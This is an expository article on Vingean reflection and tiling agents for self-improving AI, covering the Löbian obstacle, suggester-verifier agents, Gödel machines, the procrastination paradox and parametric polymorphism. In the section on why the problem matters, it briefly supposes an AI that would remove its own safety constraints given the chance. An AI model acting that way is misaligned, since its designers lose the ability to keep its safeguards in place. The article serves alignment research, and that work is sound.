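# Vingean reflection and self-trusting successor agents: what has been proved and where the work stalled

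## What it means to trust a successor you cannot predict

Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent can have good reason to trust another agent, often a smarter version of itself, whose actions it cannot predict. The usual illustration is a chess program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second, and its programmers could not have predicted its next move. They still had grounds to expect good moves, because they had written its search procedure and knew that it favoured positions from which Deep Blue would win. In *Vingean reflection*, a reference entry last revised in 2016, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this as a justified but abstract belief that the program was "trying to win".

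Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A programmer who wants a program to outplay her therefore has to give up predicting exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem in his own writing. He once tried a story along the lines of the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

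The principle has limits. In noughts and crosses everyone can learn perfect play, so no player, however clever, can surprise another. One reader of the Arbital entry also objected that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and predict every move. That is true, but the person would be running Deep Blue, so slowly that the game would be over long before they finished. Vinge's principle concerns what an agent can work out in the time it has, and an agent deciding whether to switch on a successor also has limited time.

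You can be confident that an agent will win without being able to predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each legal move Deep Blue could make in each position, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move is better than you realized, whereas you would take the same move from RandomBlue as a blunder. Your confidence in Deep Blue comes from knowing how it chooses its moves, which your probabilities for the next move don't include.

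Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares turned the observation into a research problem in a 2015 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. In the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, they argued that a self-improving agent must reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms, and that a formal model of such an agent ought to respect this. The standard model of rational choice, expected utility maximization, does not respect it. An agent in this model weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point to the classical theory's assumption of logical omniscience as the reason, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent would know its successor's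 output as soon as it knew the successor's code and inputs, so it would have nothing to take on trust.

### Trust and tiling

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue an aim, whether a program, a robot or a person. Its successor is whatever agent acts after its choice, which may be a new machine, a modified copy or the same agent a minute later. A chess player who decides to think for another minute is therefore relying on a successor. As Yudkowsky points out, the player would not bother if those further thoughts were going to aim at losing, but the player cannot check this in advance without already having the thoughts.

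*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the definitions that recent work uses. It treats an agent that lasts through time as a collection of agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) if, given the chance to modify the trustee, it does not prefer to do so. Trust is always relative to a particular range of modifications. For example, a robot might not want to change its successor's goals but still want to give it a better memory.

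This is a weak notion of trust. It requires neither warmth nor correct beliefs, so a mistaken agent may leave alone a successor that will cause a disaster.

A set of properties tiles when earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties. The term comes from geometry, because the property repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor. If a delivery robot can edit its own code and works out that it would deliver more parcels without its coded speed limit, the limit does not tile. Showing that the limit would last requires assumptions about the robot's goals and how it reasons, and those features have to last too, or the argument fails at a later step. Demski and colleagues therefore think it implausible in general that a desirable property tiles alone, and they study whole designs. In Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an agent is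 reflectively stable if it wants to go on thinking as it does now and to build others that think the same way. A harmful goal can tile as well as a harmless one, so stability does not show that a design is good.

### Speaking of the successor in general terms

How can an agent approve a successor without first finding out what it will do? The rule in this field is that the successor's inputs, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, the parts of a logical sentence that mean "for every" or "there is". Compare two arguments that a parent agent might give for building a successor:

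- The successor will take action *b*, and *b* achieves the goal.
- For every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then the goal is achieved.

Only the first needs a prediction. A parent could establish the second without learning which action the successor picks, by looking at the condition under which the successor acts. Suppose the successor's code lets it take an action only after that action has passed some check. The parent can then reason that any action the successor takes will have passed the check, that any action that passes the check achieves the goal, and hence that any action the successor takes achieves the goal.

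Most of the difficulty lies in the middle step. If the check is simple, such as "stay below 30 kilometres an hour", the parent can see directly what passing it guarantees. But a successor worth building will find plans the parent never thought of, and its check will be closer to "I have found good reason to believe this works". The parent then has to be convinced that the successor's reasons are good.

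MIRI's researchers made this precise by defining "good reason" as a formal proof. They chose proof because it was the best formal model of abstract reasoning they had, though they did not expect real machines to act on proofs alone. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, such as in autopilot software, and that an agent about to build something smarter than itself might want similar confidence.

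### Proof, truth and provability

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are sentences in an exact symbolic language, and rules for deriving further sentences. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard example whose axioms describe addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual theory of sets, is far stronger and suffices for nearly all of mathematics. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a computer can check whether a given list is a proof.

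A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. Mathematicians have every reason to think PA is consistent. If it is, adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent produces a theory that is consistent but unsound. The axiom is false, but it creates no contradiction because, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, PA cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that reasoned with this theory would never derive a contradiction, but it would accept a false axiom.

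The same odd theory illustrates the difference between proving a sentence and proving that the sentence is provable, and much of the later work depends on this distinction. Proofs are finite strings, so they can be coded as numbers, and a theory of arithmetic can then express the claim "there is a proof of S in this theory", written □S. A proof of S ends with S itself, while a proof of □S ends with the statement that a proof of S exists. If a theory like PA proves S, it also proves □S, because it can verify the proof of S. But a theory can prove □S without proving S. The theory with the extra axiom proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, but it does not prove 0 = 1.

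When a parent and its successor use the same theory, the parent knows that the successor will act only on a proof in that theory that the action achieves the goal. If the parent could read the proof, it could check it, but then it would also know the action in advance. Without the proof, the parent needs a reflection principle, which would let it infer S from □S (the statement that S is provable) for any sentence S. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove □S → S only for sentences S that it already proves.

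### Why the problem matters for self-improving AI

Soares and Fallenstein thought people were more likely to write a generally intelligent system, which would then improve itself or build something better, than to write a superintelligent one directly. The outcome would then depend heavily on how well the first system reasons about its own changes. They contrast a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Existing methods of program verification could show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom and will come up with strategies that nobody listed beforehand.

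*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no universal certifier of improvements can exist. This is consistent with Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. The result does not rule out an agent certifying particular successors, especially those designed to be easy to certify, and work on tiling theorems looks for such designs.

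An AI system may not need to be free to rewrite itself completely. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's call for research partners, one commenter preferred systems in which some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while everything beneath it grows more capable. That might make guarantees easier to obtain. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm, one cannot rule out that training has produced inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. *Seeking Collaborators* also makes a simpler argument, that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it, even if they never intend to give it that chance. This seems the better reason to care about tiling, because it does not depend on any forecast of how AI systems will improve.

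Demski and colleagues list four uses for tiling results, according to who is trusting whom. For an AI system and its successor, a tiling theorem would give conditions under which safety properties last. For agents in general, tiling tests theories of rational choice, since a theory that recommends switching to a different theory is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its action will cause, fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller, visible prize alone. An agent following the theory would take both the closed box and the visible prize once the predictor has acted, but beforehand it would prefer to become an agent that leaves the visible prize alone.

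When a human trusts an AI system, the question is whether the people who built it to a certain plan would have reason to wish they had built it differently. Demski and colleagues suggest that this case, a version of the alignment problem, may matter even more than trust between machines, because it bears on which properties are worth preserving. Demski's own work is now moving in this direction. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes a research stream at an AI safety training programme, gives the aim as clarifying how humans can justifiably trust AI systems. An AI that trusts humans is content to let them act and does not interfere when they come to modify it or shut it down, which researchers call corrigibility. Demski and colleagues concede that, in all four cases, tiling theorems are a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

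### Four tests for a proposed solution

It is easy to get trust by assuming too much, so a theorem that ends with "the agent trusts its successor" needs some questioning.

1. Does the agent avoid predicting its successor? Trust comes cheaply to an agent that can foresee everything. There are also halfway cases, in which the agent need not know the successor's action but must know exactly how good it will be. Demski and colleagues liken this to knowing the worth of your next chess move before you have found the move.

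2. Does trust survive many steps? The successor will have successors of its own. If every handover uses up a little of the agent's power to reason, a method can work perfectly well for one generation and be useless for a long line of them.

3. Does the method avoid licensing bad choices? An agent that trusts its later selves for no reason may never contradict itself, and may still put a task off forever because it can always do the task later, a failure that *Embedded Agency* lists as the procrastination paradox. A good result has to show that the work gets done, as well as that the agent is content.

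4. Could a real computer do it? Some of the mathematics relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including the one consulting them. *Seeking Collaborators* credits them with letting probabilistic agents represent themselves at all, but nobody appears able to build one. Even a method that runs on an ordinary computer may need far more time than an agent has before it must act.

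## Proof-based agents and the Löbian obstacle

A parent agent can avoid predicting its successor if it knows that every action the successor takes has to pass a check. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose check is a formal proof, and ask whether it could approve a successor of the same design. They call this design the suggester-verifier architecture. It has three parts:

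- a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation the agent might make;
- a suggester, a program that looks for something better than the default and that nobody needs to trust;
- a verifier, which decides whether to accept what the suggester proposes.

The suggester must supply, with each action it proposes, a proof in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. If the proof is invalid, or the suggester proposes nothing, the agent takes the fallback action.

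Suppose a Mars rover's fallback is to stay parked. Its suggester proposes a drive to a nearby crater and attaches a proof that driving there is at least as good as staying put. The verifier can check the proof line by line without any information about how the suggester found it. As long as everything T proves is true, the rover can expect to do at least as well as one that never moves. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that would be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A harmless fallback makes the AI almost certainly not destructive, and the suggester is meant to make it probably beneficial.

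In this model the agent makes one observation and takes one action, which includes whatever the agent does to itself. Installing new software is therefore an action, and so is leaving the software unchanged, which amounts to choosing an identical successor. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the idea from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat an agent as part of its environment. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will maximize expected utility. An agent in Orseau and Ring's framework has to establish this, as it would for any other machine.

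Programmers have begun to build systems with the same division of labour. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that programs able to modify themselves should accept only changes that come with suitable evidence, such as a proof. A language model can write both the change and the proof, and people need to trust only a small proof checker. Amin's main example is a programming language in which a program can redefine how the language itself works. The checker accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because a proof shows that existing programs will behave as before. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program can alter the checker's rules only with the approval of another checker one level up, so no checker has to approve a change to itself. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has no second checker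 and must judge a successor whose verifier is the same as its own.

### Gödel machines

The suggester-verifier agent closely resembles the Gödel machine, an earlier design that Schmidhuber describes in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a computer that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The searcher generates pairs of candidate programs and proofs until it finds a proof that running the candidate now would bring higher utility than continuing with the present code. Schmidhuber calls a statement of this form a target theorem. The machine then runs the candidate, which can overwrite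 everything, including the proof searcher.

Because running the present code includes continuing the search, the target theorem compares the candidate with every alternative the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to derive what he calls the Global Optimality Theorem: if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for another candidate. He also gives a relaxed version, in which the machine switches once it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

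Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine is essentially a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to continue as one, with the same fallback at the next step. The rover compares each proposal with staying parked, while a Gödel machine compares it with its own future performance.

People often asked Schmidhuber what would prevent later rewrites from being destructive, given that the first one may replace the proof searcher. He answered that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove the change useful given all the later changes that follow from it. The target theorem requires this, but the machine may not be able to prove such a theorem. The suggester-verifier agent is simple enough for us to write out the proof it would need.

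### The argument for approving a successor

Suppose the rover's suggester proposes installing new software. The new rover will also be a suggester-verifier agent, with its own fallback and suggester, and it will check proofs in a theory T′. The old rover needs a proof in T that installing the software is at least as good as staying parked. Fallenstein and Soares build this proof from three claims:

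1. The value of installing the software is the average value of what the new rover then does, weighted by the probability of each observation it might make. (An extra term covers the chance that something interferes with the rover, so that its software no longer determines what it does.)
2. If the new rover simply followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the old rover's staying parked.
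3. Whatever the new rover observes, its action will be at least as good as its own fallback.

If all three claims hold, installing the software is at least as good as following the new fallback, which is at least as good as staying parked, and the old rover has the theorem it needs. The first two claims are about the world, and the old rover may well be able to prove them from what it knows. The third is about how the new rover makes decisions, and it has to hold for every observation and for anything the new suggester might propose.

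The designers have already been through this reasoning once, for the old rover. They knew that it would act either on its fallback or on a proof in T, and they believed what T proves. The old rover can try to repeat their argument:

- By reading the new rover's code, it can prove that for every observation the new rover will either take its fallback action or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
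- If the new rover takes its fallback action, the third claim is trivially true.
- If T′ proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is at least as good as the fallback.

The old rover's argument covers every action the new rover might take without predicting any particular one. The problem is the last step, which goes from "T′ proves this" to "this is true". For that step, the old rover needs T to prove a reflection principle for T′: for every property φ and every number *n*, if T′ proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*). (Observations and actions can be coded as numbers, so the principle applies to them too.) The designers held the corresponding belief about T from outside the theory, but the old rover can use only what T proves.

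### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

The obvious choice is to set T′ = T, so the new rover reasons from the same axioms as the old one. Soares and Fallenstein describe the inference one would like an agent to make: my successor reasons much as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound too.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic, as PA does, and a computer can list its axioms. Suppose such a theory T had a reflection principle for itself. Applied to the sentence 0 = 1, the principle gives "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T already proves that 0 is not 1, so it would also prove that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

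One might hope to keep the principle for the sentences the rover needs and give it up for absurd ones like 0 = 1. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that this doesn't work, because T can prove □S → S only for sentences S that it already proves. In symbols:

□(□S → S) → □S

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, remarks on how counterintuitive this is. Peano arithmetic can't always prove that if it proves a sentence, then the sentence is true, though this seems safe to say even of a sentence that may be false. For example, Fermat conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^*n*) + 1 is prime. Peano arithmetic can disprove this by verifying that 2^32 + 1 is 641 times 6,700,417. Yet it can't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Fermat's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". If it could, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove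 the conjecture.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability in a theory like T:

- If T proves a sentence A, it also proves □A.
- T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- T proves □A → □□A, meaning that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

It also uses a standard technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any sentence S, this technique gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → S. L is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then S".

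1. If L is provable, then so is □L → S, because the two are equivalent. □L is provable as well, by the third fact. Putting these together, S is provable. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □S.
2. Now suppose that T proves □S → S. Combined with step 1, this means that T proves □L → S.
3. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → S, T proves S.

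These steps don't depend on what S means or whether it is true. If S is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### When both rovers use one theory

The designers could write down a theory that extends ZFC and includes the reflection principle for itself. But this theory is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, and a verifier that relied on it could be led to accept any proposal.

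Suppose instead that they add only the instance the old rover needs, namely that if T proves an action is at least as good as the new fallback, then it is. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, whatever the new rover observes. If that fallback is to stay parked, the suggester could propose driving off a cliff and attach a valid proof that this is no worse than staying parked.

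If both rovers use plain ZFC, the argument fails at its last step. The old rover can prove that the new one will act only on proofs or on its fallback, but not that what the new one proves will be true. It therefore cannot justify even a harmless rewrite, such as one that tidies up the suggester and leaves the verifier unchanged. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

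The obstacle applies to the general argument, which is supposed to work whatever the new suggester proposes. The old rover could still approve a successor simple enough to predict, or one that used a weaker theory, since ZFC proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that each agent in a line of such weaker successors must have a weaker theory than its parent, so a long line would steadily lose reasoning power.

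Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), observes that a machine in this position can't affirm that its own reasoning is sound, even before any modification. He mentions the possible fallback of letting the second machine prove theorems but not act. The first machine then judges particular results instead of vouching in advance for everything the second might conclude. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. Either way, the machine loses some of the freedom that self-improvement was meant to provide.

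An agent can't avoid the problem by refusing all rewrites, because its unchanged future self is also a successor. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an online post, concludes that most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, since they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a further one. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than keeping its present code, so it needs an upper bound on how well the present code would do. But the machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and it might happen to prove that it should adopt the best possible policy, and then adopt it. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present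 code. The relaxed target theorem would help only with rewrites that the machine could prove to be as good as this accidental outcome.

One of Schmidhuber's own examples, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, may escape this objection. It might be possible to show that the faster machine would do whatever the slower one would have done, including any lucky accidents, only sooner. That would be a useful kind of self-improvement, but the argument wouldn't cover a rewrite that changed what the machine concludes.

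The Global Optimality Theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent and the machine cannot use that assumption as a premise. Strictly, the theorem needs the axioms to be sound, since a consistent theory with a false axiom could prove that a bad rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one, and adds that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This seems to underestimate humans. An engineer who believes the axioms of ZFC is also willing to assume that ZFC is sound, and so can approve a rewrite that a machine confined to ZFC has to reject.

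### The procrastination paradox

Giving agents more trust in themselves can also go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent that has one button and two possible actions. Its goal is for somebody to press the button, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will be in the same situation at the next step, running the same code.

Pressing has a value of 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action turns out to be worth. The fallback is to press, so the agent will wait only if its suggester can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Give the agent a theory with a reflection principle for itself, and the proof is easy:

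1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
2. If it presses, the value is 1.
3. If it has a proof that waiting is at least as good, then by the reflection principle waiting is at least as good, so the value is again 1.
4. In both cases, waiting now is worth as much as pressing now.

The verifier accepts the proof and the agent waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so the same proof is available and the agent waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

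The agent's confidence at each step that the button will be pressed depends on the next step, so it never presses the button. The definition of the agent's values doesn't reveal the mistake. If the agent always waits, the definition only requires the value of waiting to equal itself, which is true for any number.

If the agent uses plain ZFC instead, it lacks the reflection principle, so step 3 is unavailable. The suggester then cannot supply a proof, and the agent takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest viewing the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The agent presses the button because it cannot assume in ZFC that its later self will be right.

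An agent that presses by default could have waited one more step without harm, because it would have pressed at the next one. So "waiting is as good as pressing" is true of this agent, but the agent can't use this fact. If its suggester could prove the statement and present the proof, it could do the same at every later step. The agent would then never press, and the statement would be false.

Both examples involve the same inference, from "my successor will have a proof" to "my successor will be right". With it, the rover would approve a sensible improvement, and the button agent would put off its only task forever. An acceptable solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let the rover approve the improvement without letting the button agent wait forever.

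### Is formal proof to blame?

Real machines will not act on proofs alone, so the whole problem may come from an unrealistic model. Hibbard raises the related objection that a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because an agent reasoning about its environment has to start from assumed probabilities, which are arbitrary.

That is a fair criticism of the rover's first two claims, which are about Mars. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of a future version of oneself. The obstacle arises in the third claim, which calls for that kind of reasoning. Better information about Mars would not help the old rover show that the new one's proofs are reliable.

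They also restate the button argument without mentioning formal proof. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then next time it will either press it or have found a good argument that it will still get pressed later. Either way the button will get pressed, so there is no need to press it now. This requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. It would apply equally to an agent that relied on statistics or hunches, as long as the agent treated the existence of a good argument it hadn't seen as enough reason to believe the conclusion.

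The informal version does show that the danger of trusting too much has little to do with logic. It is less clear how many agents would fall for it. A person would probably notice that the same reasoning will be just as persuasive tomorrow, and would press the button. The argument also depends on there being no deadline. If the agent knew that the hundredth step was the last, its final version would have nobody to rely on and would have to press, and the earlier versions would be right to count on that. A little impatience would have a similar effect. If each delay cut the value by a tenth, waiting could be worth at most 0.9, against 1 for pressing. (Impatience would not save the agent with the inconsistent theory, which can prove that 0.9 is at least 1.)

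The informal argument also does not show that every agent is unable to trust a harmless successor, because that conclusion depends on Löb's theorem and therefore on the three facts about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the same three facts hold for knowledge and belief in the standard logics, and that these logics become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. Logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. This assumption has the same form as the reflection principle, and Löb's argument turns it into a proof of everything. In logics of belief, the assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction has the same effect. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics.

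Limiting the length of proofs does not automatically avoid the obstacle either, since Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Fallenstein and Soares report that one system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. These results don't prove that every possible reasoner must fail in one of the two ways, but they make it unlikely that the problem will go away merely because an agent stops using formal proofs.

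*Embedded Agency* describes the task as walking a narrow line between the two failures. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and procrastinate. The button agent with a reflection principle for itself is inconsistent and procrastinates. Procrastination can occur without inconsistency if each agent in an endless sequence has its own theory and trusts only the next agent's theory. The theories can then all be consistent and the button can still go unpressed.

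Demski and Garrabrant add that the positive results on Vingean reflection apply only to limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that look for an action above some threshold of acceptability. The suggester-verifier agent is one of these, because it accepts any action it can prove to be as good as its fallback and is not designed to look for the best one.

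## Parametric polymorphism and chains of theories

ZFC cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a slightly stronger theory can prove this about ZFC. An obvious repair is therefore to let the old rover reason in a stronger theory than the new one. Fallenstein and Soares describe the version that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed in 2013. It starts with ZFC as T₀. Adding a reflection principle for T₀ (whatever T₀ proves is true) gives T₁, adding one for T₁ gives T₂, and so on.

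Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because none of these theories has a reflection principle for itself. All of them are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an assumption about very large infinite sets that mathematicians usually rely on to show that ZFC is consistent.

### Counting down from seven

Suppose the old rover's verifier checks proofs in T₇, and its suggester proposes new software whose verifier uses T₆. The axioms of T₇ imply that whatever T₆ proves is true, so the argument that failed in ZFC now succeeds and the old rover installs the software. The new rover can approve a successor that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh rewrite produces a rover that uses plain ZFC, and the Löbian obstacle prevents that rover from approving an eighth.

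The rover's seven rewrites may gain it little, because its unchanged future self also counts as a successor, and T₇ cannot show that a rover using T₇ is reliable. Even to justify carrying on as before, the rover would have to step down a level. If it made one such decision a minute, it would run out of levels in seven minutes.

Starting from a higher theory delays the end of the countdown but doesn't prevent it. The designers could start at T₁₀₀₀, or combine all the theories into one. A rover with the combined theory could approve a successor at any level, but it would have to pick one, and the countdown would start there. The designers could also add theories above the combined one and label them all with ordinals, which are numbers that continue past all the whole numbers. The countdown would still end, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

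### A parameter instead of a level

Parametric polymorphism, which Fallenstein devised and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented in their 2013 paper, replaces the fixed level with an unknown one. All the rovers use a single theory, Tκ, which has an extra symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) that stands for some whole number. The theory does not settle which number it is. Its new axioms say, for every property φ and every number *n*:

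If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(*n*, κ), then φ(*n*, κ − 1).

For example, if κ > 0 and Tκ proves that a battery will last κ days, a rover can conclude that the battery will last κ − 1 days. When φ does not mention κ, the axiom is an ordinary reflection principle that applies only if κ > 0. If Tκ could prove that κ > 0, it would have a reflection principle for itself and would be inconsistent, but nothing in the theory rules out κ = 0.

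Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a proof by induction that the theory is sound. The idea is to check that its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for:

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails and the new axioms hold trivially. Everything Tκ proves is therefore true when κ = 0.
- Suppose that everything Tκ proves is true when κ = 5. For κ = 6, the new axioms say that whatever Tκ proves is true when κ = 5, which is what we have just supposed. So the axioms hold, and everything Tκ proves is true when κ = 6 as well.

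The same step leads from any number to the next. The designers can carry out this induction, but the rovers cannot, because it involves the truth of everything Tκ proves.

To see how one rover approves another, let the goal be safety. At each time *t*, a rover may take an action only if it has a proof in Tκ that, if it takes the action, nothing will go wrong in the κ steps starting at *t*. If it has no such proof, it shuts down for good, which we can assume is safe. At time 0, the old rover considers installing new software that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It reasons in Tκ:

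1. If κ = 0, there are no steps in which anything could go wrong, so there is nothing to prove.
2. Suppose κ > 0. Installing the software is harmless in itself, so nothing goes wrong at time 0.
3. At time 1, the new rover will either shut down, which is safe, or take some action *c*. In the second case, Tκ proves that if the new rover takes *c*, nothing will go wrong in the κ steps starting at time 1.
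4. Since κ > 0, the new axiom applies. If the new rover takes *c*, nothing will go wrong in the κ − 1 steps starting at time 1.
5. Together with the safe step at time 0, that makes κ safe steps starting at time 0.

This is the proof the old rover needs, and it covers every action *c* without the old rover having to predict any of them. It also works when the new rover is an exact copy of the old one.

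κ is a symbol in a proof, and no rover stores it as a counter, so despite the subtraction in step 4 it doesn't run down like the levels from T₇. The old rover loses one step of guaranteed safety when it relies on the new rover's proof, and gains one back because the new rover starts one step later. At time 1 the new rover has to prove that the next κ steps will be safe, just as the old rover did at time 0, and it has the same axioms. The designers know that the old rover's theorem is true for every value of κ, however large, so they can conclude that nothing will ever go wrong.

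In the comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 LessWrong post by Squark, Nate Soares explains that a parametrically polymorphic agent never discovers anything about κ. As far as it can tell, its successors might be inconsistent after the κth step. It approves them anyway because its goal doesn't cover what happens after that.

So the method works only for goals that designers can divide into time steps. The button agent, for example, wants somebody to press the button eventually, and the nearest available goal is that somebody presses it at most κ steps from now. If the agent presses at once, it meets this goal for every κ. It can't prove that waiting would also meet it, because κ might be 0, so it presses. That avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent must also reject short, harmless delays. Soares mentions a stronger version, which Fallenstein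 was then developing, for goals that let an agent put off choosing a deadline for a while.

An agent also loses some reasoning power when it relies on distant successors. Suppose a successor proves a plain mathematical fact that does not involve κ. Its parent can conclude only that the fact holds if κ is at least 1. When the grandparent relies on the parent's conclusion, the axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, so the grandparent needs κ to be at least 2. An agent ten generations back would need κ to be at least 10, which it cannot prove. This does not affect a safety goal that gets one step shorter with each generation, but a goal without κ in it would fail at the first handover.

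*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, another online post, proposes a simpler rule that also counts steps and needs only Peano arithmetic (PA). A program X accepts a successor Y if PA proves, for every *n*, that if X can't lose within *n* steps, neither can Y. X can accept an exact copy of itself, because the statement is then trivial. X is built so that it can't lose within one step, so if PA is sound, neither can Y. Since X hands over to Y, X can't lose within two steps, so neither can Y, and so on for every number of steps. X therefore never loses. The designers assume that PA is sound in this argument, but X doesn't have to. X does need a proof that compares Y's prospects with its own, which could be hard to find if Y works very differently.

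### Squark's attempt at an infinite parameter

Squark wanted agents that could estimate expected utility, and a goal that covers only the next κ steps is of little use for this when κ is unknown. In an earlier variant, Squark gives each agent an oracle, a black box that answers questions such as "is κ greater than 1,000?" An agent may act on a proof that assumes κ > 1,000 once the oracle has confirmed it. The oracle always answers yes, and the goal no longer has to mention κ. But the agents have what Squark calls a delusion, the belief that κ is an ordinary finite number and that the line of trustworthy successors will therefore effectively end.

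*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* tries to remove the delusion by letting κ stand for an ordinal. An agent that verified that κ is at least ω, the first ordinal after all the whole numbers, would know that the line of successors is endless. It would need to verify that κ is at least ω + 1 to know that its immediate successor will know this too, and at least 2ω to know that all its successors will.

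Soares objected that no decreasing sequence of ordinals is infinite. Squark replied that the ordinals in this construction don't decrease, but later found an error elsewhere in the proof. Approving a successor involves replacing κ with κ − 1, which works for 7 or ω + 1 but not for ω, because no ordinal comes immediately before ω. Squark added a notice that the construction was wrong and left the post up for the discussion.

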